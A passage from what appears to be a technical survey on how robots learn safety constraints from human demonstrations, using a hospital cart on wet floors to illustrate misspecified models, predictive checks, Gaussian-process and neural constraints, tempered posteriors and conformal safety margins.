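Bobu and colleagues also warn that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if its family is very expressive. At the extreme, a family that can forbid everything except the demonstrated paths explains the data well at any β, so the test never fails. Bobu and colleagues expect that a large amount of varied input would eventually expose a wrong family, because no single hypothesis would fit every demonstration, even if each one fit some hypothesis. Their experiments used only a few features and so don't show how much input a more expressive family would need.

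For the original hospital carts, β can't be used to detect a misspecified family. Choosing speeds uniformly up to the limit is the same as choosing with β = 0, so β is already at its minimum when the family is correct and can't fall further when wet floors make the drivers slower.

### Predictive checks

A predictive check looks for ways in which the real data differ from data that the fitted model would generate. Gelman and Shalizi recommend simulating new data sets from the posterior and comparing them with the real one, preferably on a graph. For the 100 cart trips, the steps are:

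1. Draw a limit c from the posterior.
2. Simulate 100 trips, with speeds chosen uniformly between 0 and c.
3. Calculate a summary of the simulated trips, called a test statistic, such as the number slower than 1 m/s.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one.

In symbols, with y for the real data, y_rep for a simulated data set and T for the statistic, the result is the p-value

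P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y), where p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | c) · p(c | y) dc

The fitted limit of 2.0 m/s predicts that about 50 of the 100 trips will be below 1 m/s. The actual number is about 60, made up of all 20 wet trips and about half of the 80 dry ones. The standard error is 5 trips, so the deviation is 2 standard errors and the p-value is about 2%, which many people would dismiss. With 400 trips, the model predicts 200 slow ones and about 240 occur. The standard error is then 10 trips, so the deviation is 4 standard errors, which is hard to ignore.

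The extra data made the posterior more certain of the wrong limit, but it also made the error easier to detect. This supports Gelman and Shalizi's case for checking models from outside the posterior. A predictive check can reject the whole family without a rival model to replace it. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists knew Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had relativity and quantum mechanics.

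One alternative is to add a candidate called "none of the above" and compute its posterior probability with Bayes' rule. Gelman and Shalizi reject this because the posterior depends heavily on the likelihood assigned to the data under the new candidate. For the carts, "none of the above" could mean that speeds are uniform from 0 to 10 m/s, which makes the recorded speeds 5¹⁰⁰ times less likely than a limit of 2.0 m/s does. It could also mean separate limits for wet and dry floors, which, given a record of which floors were wet, makes the speeds about a million times more likely than the 2.0 m/s limit does. The posterior probability of "none of the above" could therefore be close to 0 or close to 1, depending on which meaning the designer chose.

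Passing a check is good evidence that an error is absent only if the model would probably have failed had the error been there. Gelman and Shalizi take this idea, called severity, from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Suppose the tester rejects the model when the p-value is below 5%. The count of slow trips would then expose the wrong limit in only about 63% of data sets with 100 trips, but in more than 99% of those with 400. If only 5% of trips were on wet floors, it would take 1,600 trips just to reach an average deviation of 2 standard errors.

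### Choosing a revealing statistic

Some statistics can never reveal a problem. If the tester compares top speeds instead of slow trips, the p-value is about 50% whatever the drivers did, because the learner sets its limit just above the fastest recorded trip and the simulated top speed is therefore higher than the real one almost exactly half the time. Statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks have enough power, since they test a model on the data used to fit it. Gelman and Shalizi note that even the critics want to be able to reject a model without a specific alternative.

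They advise testers to think of an error that would spoil the conclusion they care about, then choose a statistic that is sensitive to it. For the carts, an obvious worry is that the limit depends on whether the floor is wet. The learner has no feature for wetness, but the tester can look up when the cleaners were at work and split the trips accordingly. All 20 wet trips are slower than 1 m/s. Under the fitted model, each trip has a one-half probability of being that slow, so the probability that all 20 would be is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The same 100 trips gave an unremarkable 2% before, but splitting them this way shows that the family is wrong and that it needs to account for wetness.

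Even a tester who doesn't think of wet floors may notice that something is wrong with the model. Gelman and Shalizi observe that statistical models usually treat their errors as noise without a pattern, so any pattern in the errors is a reason for suspicion. Suppose the hospital washes its floors once during the recording and the 20 wet trips are consecutive. The longest run of slow trips is then at least 20. In simulated data sets of 100 trips each, the longest run is typically about six and reaches 20 only about once in 25,000 data sets.

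Gelman and Shalizi found a missing dependence in this way in their work on American voting. Their model predicted votes from income and let each state be more or less Republican overall, but it assumed that income had the same effect in every state. State-by-state graphs of the survey data against the model's predictions showed that the voting gap between rich and poor was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

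A tester who tries many splits will find some strange results by luck. If the tester splits the trips in 40 ways that have nothing to do with the limit, about two of the splits will have p-values below 5%. Trying many splits is unlikely to explain the wet-floor result, because even after a thousand splits the chance of getting a one-in-a-million result by luck is at most one in a thousand. A p-value of 2% could easily be luck after many splits, so the tester should repeat that check on new trips.

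A larger deviation also doesn't mean a more dangerous error. In the earlier variation with dry floors and drivers who preferred to go slowly, the learned limit was typically about 1.83 m/s instead of 2. About 75 of 100 trips are then slower than 1 m/s, compared with a prediction of about 54. This error is on the safe side, but it produces a deviation of roughly 4 standard errors, while the dangerous wet-floor error produced only 2. Gelman and Shalizi assume that a model is wrong, so they consider a check useful for learning how the model fails.

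### Held-out tasks

Builders often test a model on data they didn't use to fit it. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues favour this, arguing that a good fit to past decisions is of little practical interest in itself. But the choice of which data to set aside matters a great deal.

If the hospital sets aside 20 trips at random, about four of them will be on wet floors, the same proportion as in the rest. A common score is the average log-likelihood of the held-out trips. Under a limit of 2.0, every speed up to 2.0 has a probability density of one half, so each held-out trip gets the same score whether the driver went slowly on a wet floor or faster on a dry one. The held-out score therefore matches the training score exactly, and the builder may take this as evidence that the model fits.

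Holding out whole tasks or places for testing is better. The hospital could fit the limit on wards with dry floors and test it on a ward where the cleaners are working. If all 20 drivers there stay below 1 m/s, the problem will be obvious in a plot of the speeds, although the log-likelihood still wouldn't show it.

Held-out demonstrations are much better at exposing constraints that are too strict than ones that are too loose. If a careful driver does something that the learned constraint forbids, that one trip shows an error. A constraint that is too loose never produces such a contradiction, because careful people obey the stricter true one. The only sign is that they don't use the extra freedom. For example, the delivery robot with the wrong braking formula learned from slow trips that it could pass one metre from a person at 2 m/s, but in held-out trips at that speed, its operators would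 never come closer than two metres. This is evidence of a missing restriction only if the operators had a reason to go closer, such as a shorter route, so the tester should choose held-out tasks in which the unsafe option would save time.

### When there are no data to fail on

Suppose all 100 trips took place on dry floors. The speeds are uniform up to 2.0 m/s, as the model predicts. At least one limit is feasible, the count of slow trips is close to 50, and there are no suspicious runs. Every test passes, and the model is correct for dry floors, but the cart will still drive at up to 2.0 m/s the first time it crosses a wet one.

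Before relying on any of these tests, the builder should list the conditions in which the system will operate and count the demonstrations in each. The counts don't have to be large. If the true limit on wet floors is 1 m/s, every wet trip will be slower than that, but the fitted model gives this a probability of only about 3% for five trips and about 0.1% for ten. Recording ten trips on a freshly washed floor might take a morning.

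*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a program that can help with part of this search by looking for features that the demonstrations leave underspecified. It is based on the idea that people keep a feature nearly constant across demonstrations when they care about it and have the chance to show it, so a feature that varies widely may need more attention. The robot then explains in plain language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. It recovered the intended reward significantly better with these requests than with random ones.

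The idea may need adapting for constraints, because a careful driver's speed can vary freely as long as it stays below the limit. It also applies only to features the robot already has. A robot with a wetness sensor could request demonstrations on wet floors, but the hospital's learner has no wetness feature, so a person has to think of wetness.

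## Widening the constraint family

Once the hospital knows that wet floors matter, it can give its learner a wider constraint family, with more complicated shapes, a new variable, or both. A wider family is more likely to contain the true constraint, but the learner then has to distinguish between more candidates using the same demonstrations.

### Adding boxes until the data fit

A designer who doesn't know the shape of a forbidden region can build it out of simple pieces. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, use boxes with sides parallel to the axes, since enough small boxes can approximate almost any region. Their program works as follows:

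1. It samples paths that cost less than a demonstration and obey every known rule. If the demonstrator was optimal, each of these paths must break the unknown constraint somewhere.
2. It looks for a single box that contains no demonstrated state and at least one state from every cheaper path.
3. If no such box exists, it tries two boxes, then three, and stops at the first number that works.

Let N* be the number of boxes needed to represent the true region, and N the number that the program uses. If N is at least N*, every state in the guaranteed-safe set is safe. The spare boxes can be empty, so the true constraint is still in the family and the proof for a known shape applies. If N is smaller than N*, the guarantee can fail.

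Chou and colleagues prove this with an example in which one box has to contain two forbidden points. Any such box also contains the whole rectangle that has those points at opposite corners, so the program labels the rectangle guaranteed unsafe even if part of it is safe.

The opposite error, assuming too few boxes, is more dangerous. Suppose a warehouse has two pallets. The demonstrators pass close to every side of the first but never have a reason to go near the second. One box is enough to explain their paths, and any box that fits must lie within the ring of paths around the first pallet. The program therefore labels the second pallet's position guaranteed safe.

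More boxes would prevent this error, but data alone can't tell the designer how many are enough. The smallest number that fits is only a lower bound on N*, because there may always be part of the constraint that no demonstration has touched. If the program stops too early, the only guarantee left is that every box it draws overlaps the true forbidden region. (Otherwise, it could have deleted that box and explained the data with fewer.)

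The designer can choose a number of boxes that is sure to be large enough, but Chou and colleagues warn that the guaranteed sets may then be small. Unless boxes have a minimum size, one spare box is enough to shrink the guaranteed-safe set to the states that the demonstrators visited, because the data can't rule out a tiny box around any other state.

In one experiment, the forbidden region was a U, which takes exactly three boxes to represent. With two demonstrations, two boxes were enough to fit the data, but they covered too much, and accuracy fell. The third demonstration forced the program to add a third box. Accuracy recovered, but the share of the map the program could label with certainty fell. An earlier method that divides the map into cells was accurate throughout but labelled much less of the map, because it does not extrapolate beyond the observed paths.

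The researchers chose these demonstrations to be informative. When they used 35 random pairs of starts and goals instead, the program was about as accurate but needed more demonstrations to find the forbidden region, because many of the paths never came near it.

The other experiment used a diagonal bar, which no finite number of these boxes can match exactly. The program needed 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes for one, two, three and four demonstrations, respectively. A designer who saw the count stay at six might wrongly conclude that the true constraint was made of six boxes. The learned region was still close to the bar, so a family that excludes the true constraint can be good enough in practice.

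### Gaussian-process constraints

*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) avoids choosing how many pieces the constraint has. It describes the constraint by an unknown function g, where g ≤ 0 means safe, and uses a Gaussian process to assign probabilities to the possible choices of g.

For each moment of a demonstration, the program first checks whether the demonstrator's choice could be optimal without the unknown constraint. If not, the demonstrator must be at the edge of the constraint, where g is zero. The program then works out the direction in which g increases, and keeps the points where only one direction is possible. None of this requires a formula for g. The Gaussian process estimates g elsewhere from these points and directions, and a planner uses it to calculate the probability that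 a whole path is safe.

The researchers compared this method with a union of boxes and a neural network on five simulated constraints. Each cell below gives the percentage of states wrongly labelled safe, then the percentage wrongly labelled unsafe. The version with a margin labels a state safe only if g is at least two standard deviations below zero.

| True constraint | Gaussian process | Gaussian process with margin | Boxes | Neural network |
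|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a hollow cup | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0 / 3.5 | 22.6 / 5.3 | 52.7 / 0 |
| Hills too high for a car | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.07 / 64.8 | 5.9 / 0.1 | 15.6 / 0 |
| Two boxes | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.19 / 86.6 | 0 / 0 | 10.9 / 0 |
| A tree | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.004 / 31.4 | 14.9 / 0.2 | 23.4 / 0 |
| Obstacle for a jointed arm | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.01 / 70.6 | 17.2 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.2 |

The Gaussian process did far better than the box method on irregular shapes. Part of the difference comes from computing time, because the box problem gets exponentially harder as boxes are added. The researchers stopped the box search after one hour for the hills, two for the tree and six for the arm. When the forbidden region was two boxes and the box method was given this fact, it made no mistakes.

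The safety margin removes nearly all the dangerous errors, but it wrongly forbids more than 60% of states for three of the five constraints. The Gaussian process's uncertainty is high far from the data, so a cautious planner stays close to where the demonstrators went. Chou and colleagues note that this can be desirable, since there may be obstacles that no demonstration has revealed. They also list it as a limitation because it can restrict the robot needlessly.

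The method still makes strong assumptions. It treats the true g as a random draw from the Gaussian process, whose kernel in these experiments favours smooth functions. The sharp corners of the two boxes therefore caused ripples in the learned constraint. The method also needs to know the demonstrators' costs and how the system moves, and it requires the demonstrations to be exactly locally optimal. The stated probability that a path is safe depends on all these assumptions. All eleven plans reported for the car and the drone near the tree, each with a stated probability of at least 90%, were safe. That is encouraging, but it would happen about 9% of the time even if each plan's real probability of being safe were only 80%.

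The designer also chooses the inputs to g, and no kernel can make up for a missing one. Suppose speed is the only input for the drivers who always go exactly at their limit, 2 m/s on dry floors and 1 m/s on wet ones. The program finds that g is zero and increasing at both speeds, which is possible for a continuous function only if it falls back through zero between them. The learned constraint would then forbid speeds just above 1 m/s and permit speeds just below 2 m/s, on every floor. The more flexible family can fit the data with this absurd rule, whereas with a single limit the same data failed the feasibility test after two trips, which at least exposed the error.

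### Neural constraints

A neural network can represent constraints of almost any shape in its inputs, and it scales to more data than a Gaussian process. Because of this flexibility, the constraint it learns depends heavily on the training objective.

Zhang and colleagues trained their network on two signals. The first comes from optimality conditions on the expert's own path, and the second from simulated paths that would have earned more reward than the expert's, which the network learns to score as unsafe. To see what each signal contributes, they also trained networks on each signal alone and measured what share of a separate set of movements each network permitted.

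| Simulated robot and constraint | Truly permitted | Better paths only | Optimality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Four-legged, joint motion | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

The network trained only on better paths ranked states well by how dangerous they were, but it forbade everything because it had not learned which score should separate safe states from unsafe ones. Given one safe and one unsafe state chosen at random, it gave the unsafe one the worse score 78% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the network trained only on optimality.

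Where the line falls depends partly on a regulariser, a term in the training objective that discourages the network from scoring the expert's states as very safe. In a version without the full optimality conditions, removing this term raised the permitted share for the hopper from 9% to 45% but barely changed the quality of the ranking. The designer sets the term's weight, and the demonstrations don't determine what it should be.

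Zhang and colleagues made a similar choice in the maze experiments. To compare methods, they labelled the 15% of map positions with the highest scores as unsafe. This is a reasonable way to put different scores on a common scale, but it fixes the size of the forbidden region in advance. The method's good overlap with the true regions is therefore evidence that it learned their location and shape, but not evidence that it learned their size.

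When the method used both signals, policies trained with its learned constraints broke the true constraint in an average of 3 to 74 out of 1,000 time steps, depending on the robot, compared with 82 to 170 for the main earlier method. Replacing the half-cheetah's known reward with a network trained to predict its values raised violations from 54 steps to 134. Training the network to also match how the true reward changes from state to state reduced violations to 51, but this requires access to the true reward.

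### Teaching a missing variable

If the family lacks a relevant variable, a person can sometimes teach that variable to the learner directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) describes a robot arm that prompts a person for a new feature when its confidence that existing features explain a correction falls below a threshold. The person then provides demonstrations called feature traces. To teach "distance from the laptop", for example, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance is comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

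The robot assumes that the feature decreases along each trace. Every pair of states on a trace is then a comparison, so a trace of 40 states provides 780 of them. A neural network φ learns from these comparisons through the model

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

Training also encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The robot then adds φ to its list of features and goes back to the correction it couldn't explain.

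Simple features need little data. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), four traces from an expert were enough to teach the network the distance to the table or the laptop well. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more traces, and even then the network learned only its general shape. The network also picked up accidental correlations between positions and orientations in the arm's raw data, so the researchers gave it only whichever of the two was relevant.

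Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each feature. Their features had much smaller errors than untrained networks and were not significantly worse than those taught by experts, though with so few people a real difference could easily go undetected. All twelve had a technical background. The researchers also told them which features to teach, whereas a nurse who stops a cart would first have to work out that wetness was the problem.

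For three tasks with one feature missing, Bobu and colleagues also compared the method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. The rewards built on taught features were more accurate, even when the features came from the twelve participants and the network had expert demonstrations from the real arm. The 2022 study also tried teaching every feature from scratch. The method still usually beat the network, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features.

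Bobu and colleagues built the method for rewards and warn that people may find it cumbersome to teach discontinuous features such as constraints. A rule like "no closer than 30 centimetres" has only two values, so most of a trace shows no change. It is probably easier to teach a smooth quantity, such as distance, and let the learner infer the limit from demonstrations. Traces also can't make up for a missing sensor, so a cart that can't detect water can't learn wetness from them.

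### Wet floors with the feature added

Suppose the hospital fits a wetness sensor and gives the family two limits, one for dry floors and one for wet floors, each with a flat prior. The 80 dry trips now inform only the dry limit. The 20 wet trips, with a top speed of 1.0 m/s, inform only the wet limit, whose posterior density is proportional to c⁻²⁰ above 1.0. Integrating gives

P(wet limit > 1.5) = (1.0 / 1.5)¹⁹ ≈ 0.0005

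Under the old family, this probability was 1, based on the same trips. The 95% interval for the wet limit is now 1.00 to 1.17 m/s.

With only two wet trips and the same top speed, the exponent is 1 instead of 19:

P(wet limit > 1.5) = 1.0 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

The 95% interval then runs from 1 to 20 m/s, which is useless as an estimate but accurately reflects the limited evidence from two trips. In either case, a planner that requires 95% confidence would not drive at 1.5 m/s on a wet floor.

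With so little data, the prior matters a lot. If the designer knows that no cart can exceed 3 m/s and cuts the prior off there, the 0.67 becomes 0.5, while the result for 20 trips hardly changes. After a single wet trip, a flat prior with no upper limit doesn't produce a posterior, because the total probability is infinite.

### What the extra room costs

In the wet-floor example, the guaranteed-safe set correctly loses speeds between 1 and 2 m/s on wet floors, which were never safe. But the set also shrinks when the designer adds distinctions that don't matter.

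Suppose the hospital has 20 corridors and the model gives each one its own dry limit and wet limit, although the true limits are the same everywhere. If the trips are spread evenly, each corridor has four dry trips and one wet one. The learner can guarantee that a speed is safe only up to the fastest trip it has seen in that corridor under the same conditions. The fastest of four speeds chosen uniformly up to 2 m/s averages 1.6 m/s, and a single wet trip averages 0.5 m/s. The cart would therefore be slower than necessary almost everywhere, and in a newly opened corridor no speed above zero would be guaranteed safe.

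A wider family can also leave the learner unable to choose between explanations, because it may add rules that fit the data as well as the existing ones. Suppose the learner in the bridge example can now see the lion, and its family also includes the rule "whichever bridge has the lion is off limits". The first ten crossings fit this rule and "lower bridge off limits" equally well. With equal priors, each rule ends up with a probability of about 50%, whereas "lower bridge off limits" had a probability of 99.9998% under the narrow family.

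The wider family's uncertainty is useful on the morning the lion moves to the upper bridge. The upper bridge still counts as safe under the narrow family, but under the wider one each bridge has only a 50% chance of being safe, so a cautious planner would wait. After the expert crosses by the lower bridge, the probability of the lion rule is above 99.999%. If the lion never moved, no number of crossings would distinguish the two rules.

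Designers therefore have to decide which distinctions are worth including in the constraint family. Chou and colleagues suggest combining a simple but insufficient formula with a Gaussian process in future work. This might suit a constraint that mostly follows a known law, such as the one for braking distance, but has local exceptions.

### Leaving room for "none of these"

Every family so far consists only of rules that somebody could describe in advance. A designer might also reserve some probability for "none of these", though Gelman and Shalizi object that the result depends on the likelihood chosen for that option.

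Suppose the original bridge learner, which can't see lions, reserves 5% of its prior probability for "none of these" and divides the rest equally among its three candidates. Under "none of these", the designer assumes that the expert follows some unknown rule and is equally likely to take either bridge. After ten upper crossings, "lower bridge off limits" fits the data so well that the probability of "none of these" has fallen to about 0.015%. The learner is therefore more than 99.9% sure that the upper bridge is safe on the morning when the lion moves. After the expert crosses the lower bridge, the probability of "none of these" rises to 98%.

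The reserved probability is a useful warning, but only after the family has visibly failed. It also doesn't determine which bridge to use, because the coin-flip likelihood predicts what the expert will do and contains no information about what is forbidden. The hypothesis that nothing is off limits has the remaining 2% of the probability, so the probability that the lower bridge is safe could be anything from 2% to 100%, depending on what the designer assumes about the unknown rule.

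The designer could instead keep the 5% fixed, whatever the data. This caps the learner's confidence at 95%, but the 5% is the same for a slow cart on a dry floor as for a fast one on a wet floor, so a planner can't use it to tell safe actions from dangerous ones.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case result over the set. For the hospital, one hypothesis might be "the limit on dry floors is 2 m/s, and the limit on wet floors could be anything". This can be true even though nobody knows the wet limit, so the agent doesn't have to assume a false rule for wet floors.

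This is a principled way to choose under ignorance, but someone still has to know to leave the wet-floor limit open. The probability that 0.5 m/s is safe on a wet floor can then be anything from 0 to 1, and so can the probability for 1.5 m/s. In the worst case, both speeds break the limit, so the constraint gives the cart no reason to prefer the slower one. If standing still is always allowed, the cart stops at the edge of the puddle. To move on, it needs either data from trips on wet floors or an assumption about the wet-floor limit, such as that it is never below 0.5 m/s.

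## Correcting the uncertainty estimate without changing the family

Widening the family helps only if someone has some idea of what is missing from it. Two other repairs leave the family as it is. One changes the Bayesian update so that the learner draws weaker conclusions from the same data. The other bases a safety margin on observed violations instead of the learner's own probabilities.

### A regression that gets worse with more data

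Much of the case for changing the update comes from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014), which shows that a posterior can fail to concentrate on even the best-fitting member of a misspecified family.

In the simplest experiment, a coin toss decides how the computer generates each data point (x, y). On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both zero. The learner predicts y from x using polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and assumes that the noise has the same variance at every x. This assumption is the only thing wrong with the family. Its best-fitting member is the flat line y = 0, which is also the true relationship, and the prior gives flat lines a substantial probability.

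After 100 points, the posterior's average prediction was a wiggly curve that predicted new points badly. As the data grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated models. The points at (0, 0) caused this failure, although they lie exactly on the correct line. Ordinary Bayesian updating worked very well when the learner saw only the noisy points.

This happens because a Bayesian learner predicts with an average over many curves, and the average can fit the data better than any single curve. Curves that agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere combine into a prediction that is precise at zero and vague everywhere else, which matches these data. No single curve in the family can do this, because each has only one variance. The posterior therefore favours a mixture of bad curves, an effect that Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression.

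The theorems about posteriors settling on the best-fitting member don't rule this out, because they require stricter conditions when the family is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen built their example to show what can happen in principle, and they say further study is needed to determine whether it happens with real data. Constraint learners may have this problem, since drivers probably behave alike in a narrow doorway and very differently in a wide corridor.

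### Giving the data less weight

Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, which is usually between 0 and 1. The result is a tempered (or generalized) posterior:

P(C | D, η) = P(D | C)^η · P(C) / Σ P(D | C′)^η · P(C′)

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data and keeps its prior. In the bridge example, an η of 0.1 makes ten upper crossings count as one, so the probability that the lower bridge is off limits is 79% instead of 99.9998%.

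Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with an algorithm called SafeBayes:

1. List some values of η, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.
2. For each value, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Calculate how badly each candidate predicts the next observation, as −log p(x | C), and average this loss over the tempered posterior.
4. Add up the losses over all the observations, and pick the η with the smallest total.

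The usual Bayesian score averages the candidates' predictions before taking the logarithm, so a mixture of bad curves can score well. In step 3, SafeBayes instead scores each curve separately and then averages the scores, which penalises the mixture for each bad curve in it. The two scores are close when the posterior is concentrated. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose η with the usual score, they got values near 1 and no improvement.

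In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted new points very well. When the model was correct, it did hardly any worse than ordinary Bayesian updating. But the repair worked so well because the family already contained the right line.

### Getting the width right

An η that gives good predictions doesn't necessarily give intervals with the right coverage. Wu and Martin compare SafeBayes with three other ways to choose η. The first matches the information the learner gains from the data to the gain expected under a correct model. The second matches the posterior's spread to the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data. The third targets coverage directly by resampling the data many times, computing an interval from each resample, and adjusting η until 95% of the intervals contain the original estimate. This third method gave the most reliable coverage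 in their simulations, though in some examples the model was too wrong for any of the four methods to fix.

Suppose the hospital drivers who aim for the limit miss it by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, which the learner knows, and each trip has a 20% chance of being on a wet floor. After 100 trips averaging 1.8 m/s, the ordinary 95% interval for the single limit runs from 1.76 to 1.84. Because some floors are wet, the real speeds vary more than the learner expects, and such intervals contain the best-fitting value of 1.8 only about 62% of the time. A coverage correction with η = 0.2 widens the interval to run from 1.71 to 1.89 and raises the coverage to 95%.

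That is the right width for the wrong number, because the corrected interval contains neither the dry limit nor the wet one.

A single η also widens the posterior equally in every direction, while the covariance mismatch can be worse for some parameters than for others. Frazier and colleagues avoid this, and the need to choose η at all, by replacing the likelihood. Let m(θ) be the gradient of the log-likelihood, summed over the n observations, and W(θ) an estimate of how much the gradient varies from one observation to the next. Their Q-posterior is

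Q(θ) ∝ P(θ) · |W(θ)|^(−1/2) · exp(−m(θ)ᵀ W(θ)⁻¹ m(θ) / 2n)

If the real observations vary more than the model predicts, W is larger and the posterior is wider. For the drivers above, this correction also gives an interval of about 1.71 to 1.89, again centred on 1.8.

### What a tempered posterior does on wet floors

In the original cart example, drivers choose speeds uniformly up to the limit, and the posterior density after 100 trips is proportional to c⁻¹⁰⁰ above 2.0 m/s. With η = 0.1 it is proportional to c⁻¹⁰, so

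P(c > 2.1) = (2.0 / 2.1)⁹ ≈ 0.64

compared with 0.008 before. The 95% interval now runs from 2.00 to 2.79 m/s. But the likelihood of any limit below 2.0 is zero, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The learner remains certain that 1.5 m/s is safe on a wet floor.

All the extra uncertainty from tempering is on the permissive side, so a planner that requires 95% confidence can drive at up to 2.011 m/s under the tempered posterior, compared with 2.001 m/s under the ordinary one. The bridge learner has the same problem after the lion moves, because it assigns probability 1 to "nothing is off limits" for every value of η.

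Hard limits also break the methods. Whenever a driver sets a new record speed, the tempered posterior still includes some limits below that speed. Those limits have infinite loss, so the SafeBayes total is infinite for every η and can't be used to choose one. The Q-posterior fails because every trip has the same gradient, −1/c, which makes W zero.

### Setting a margin from observed violations

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to bound the next one. It doesn't model where errors come from, so the true constraint doesn't need to be in the family. In the robot arm test with the bottle of rice, conformal prediction set the shield's threshold.

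The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the data used for learning. Suppose the hospital's learned limit is 2.0 m/s, and a safety officer goes along on 99 new trips and writes down the highest safe speed on each. To find a margin that fails on at most a fraction ε of trips, the hospital then does the following:

1. Choose a score that measures the learner's error. Here it is the learned limit minus the officer's limit, which is 0 on a dry floor and 1 on a wet one.
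2. Calculate the score for each of the N calibration trips and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and take the k-th smallest score. With 99 trips and an ε of 5%, k is 95.
4. Subtract this score from the learned limit on every future trip.

If the new trip comes from the same source as the calibration trips, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration trips, because with fewer, k would be larger than N.

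When a fifth of trips are on wet floors, about 20 of the 99 scores are 1. The margin is then 1 m/s, and the cart drives at 1 m/s everywhere. That is half the safe speed on dry floors, but it is safe on wet ones, which no choice of η could achieve.

### Safe on 95% of trips, unsafe on every wet one

Now suppose that only 5% of trips are on wet floors. If the 99 calibration trips happen to include four wet ones or fewer, the 95th smallest score is 0 and the hospital adds no margin. This happens about 44% of the time. The cart then drives at 2.0 m/s on every floor, and its violation rate is

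0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 5%

The 95% guarantee is an average over all trips, so it still holds even though every wet trip breaks the limit. If five of the calibration trips are wet, the margin jumps to 1 m/s.

The hospital could instead calibrate wet and dry trips separately. It would then need at least 19 wet trips for a 95% guarantee on wet floors, and the cart would need a way to detect whether the floor is wet.

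The guarantee requires that the calibration and deployment cases be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely, and that the labels reflect the true constraint. If the officer watches on a video feed that doesn't show water, every score will be 0. Calibrating on the speeds of careful drivers doesn't work either. In the original example, a threshold of about 1.9 m/s covers 95% of their trips, but this describes how fast people drive rather than how fast is safe.

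### Learning from a stop button

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, get their labels from a person who watches a robot and stops it when it looks unsafe. The program records the state at each stop. A new state's score is its distance to the nearest recorded unsafe state minus its distance to the nearest safe one, and the program warns when this score is below a threshold.

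Because there are only a few failures to learn from, the method doesn't set any aside. It scores each unsafe state against the other unsafe states and uses the k-th smallest score as the threshold. A proof shows that this reuse of the data is valid. The warning system then misses at most a fraction ε of the runs that become unsafe, on average over training sets. If the robot fails in a fraction β of its runs, the chance of a failure without a warning is at most ε · β. With N unsafe states, the smallest ε the method allows is 1/(N + 1), or about 4% for 25 states.

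One test of the method used a simulated quadcopter whose planner didn't know about four pillars in the room. The quadcopter crashed in 52% of its flights. With 25 crashes as data and an ε of 20%, the bound on unwarned crashes is about 10% of flights. There were no unwarned crashes in 50 test flights that ended at the first warning.

In another experiment, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights of a camera-guided quadcopter and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss a gate. The warning system used compressed images and kept its average miss rate below the target at every setting tested. The guarantee on the miss rate holds for any measure of distance, but with a poor measure the system also flags many safe flights. The camera-only shield in the rice experiment had the same weakness.

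When two people label the data, their ideas of safety may differ. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate region from each person's labels and checking how well it covers the other person's stops. If the coverage is poor, the robot can treat both regions as unsafe.

They also tested what happens when the calibration data lack one kind of failure. With ε at 5%, they varied how often the quadcopter started on each side of the room, and therefore which pillars it tended to hit. The miss rate stayed near 5% as long as the calibration data included crashes on both sides, even in the wrong proportions. When all the data came from one side, the miss rate rose steeply as flights from the other side became more common. Their bound for this situation is

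miss rate ≤ ε + (N / (N + 1)) · (2d − d²)

where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of failures. If a new kind of failure makes up a tenth of all failures, d is 0.1, and with 25 unsafe states the guaranteed miss rate rises from 5% to 23%. For a hospital that calibrated only on dry floors, slipping on a wet floor would be a new kind of failure.

### Correcting for a wrong model of the machine

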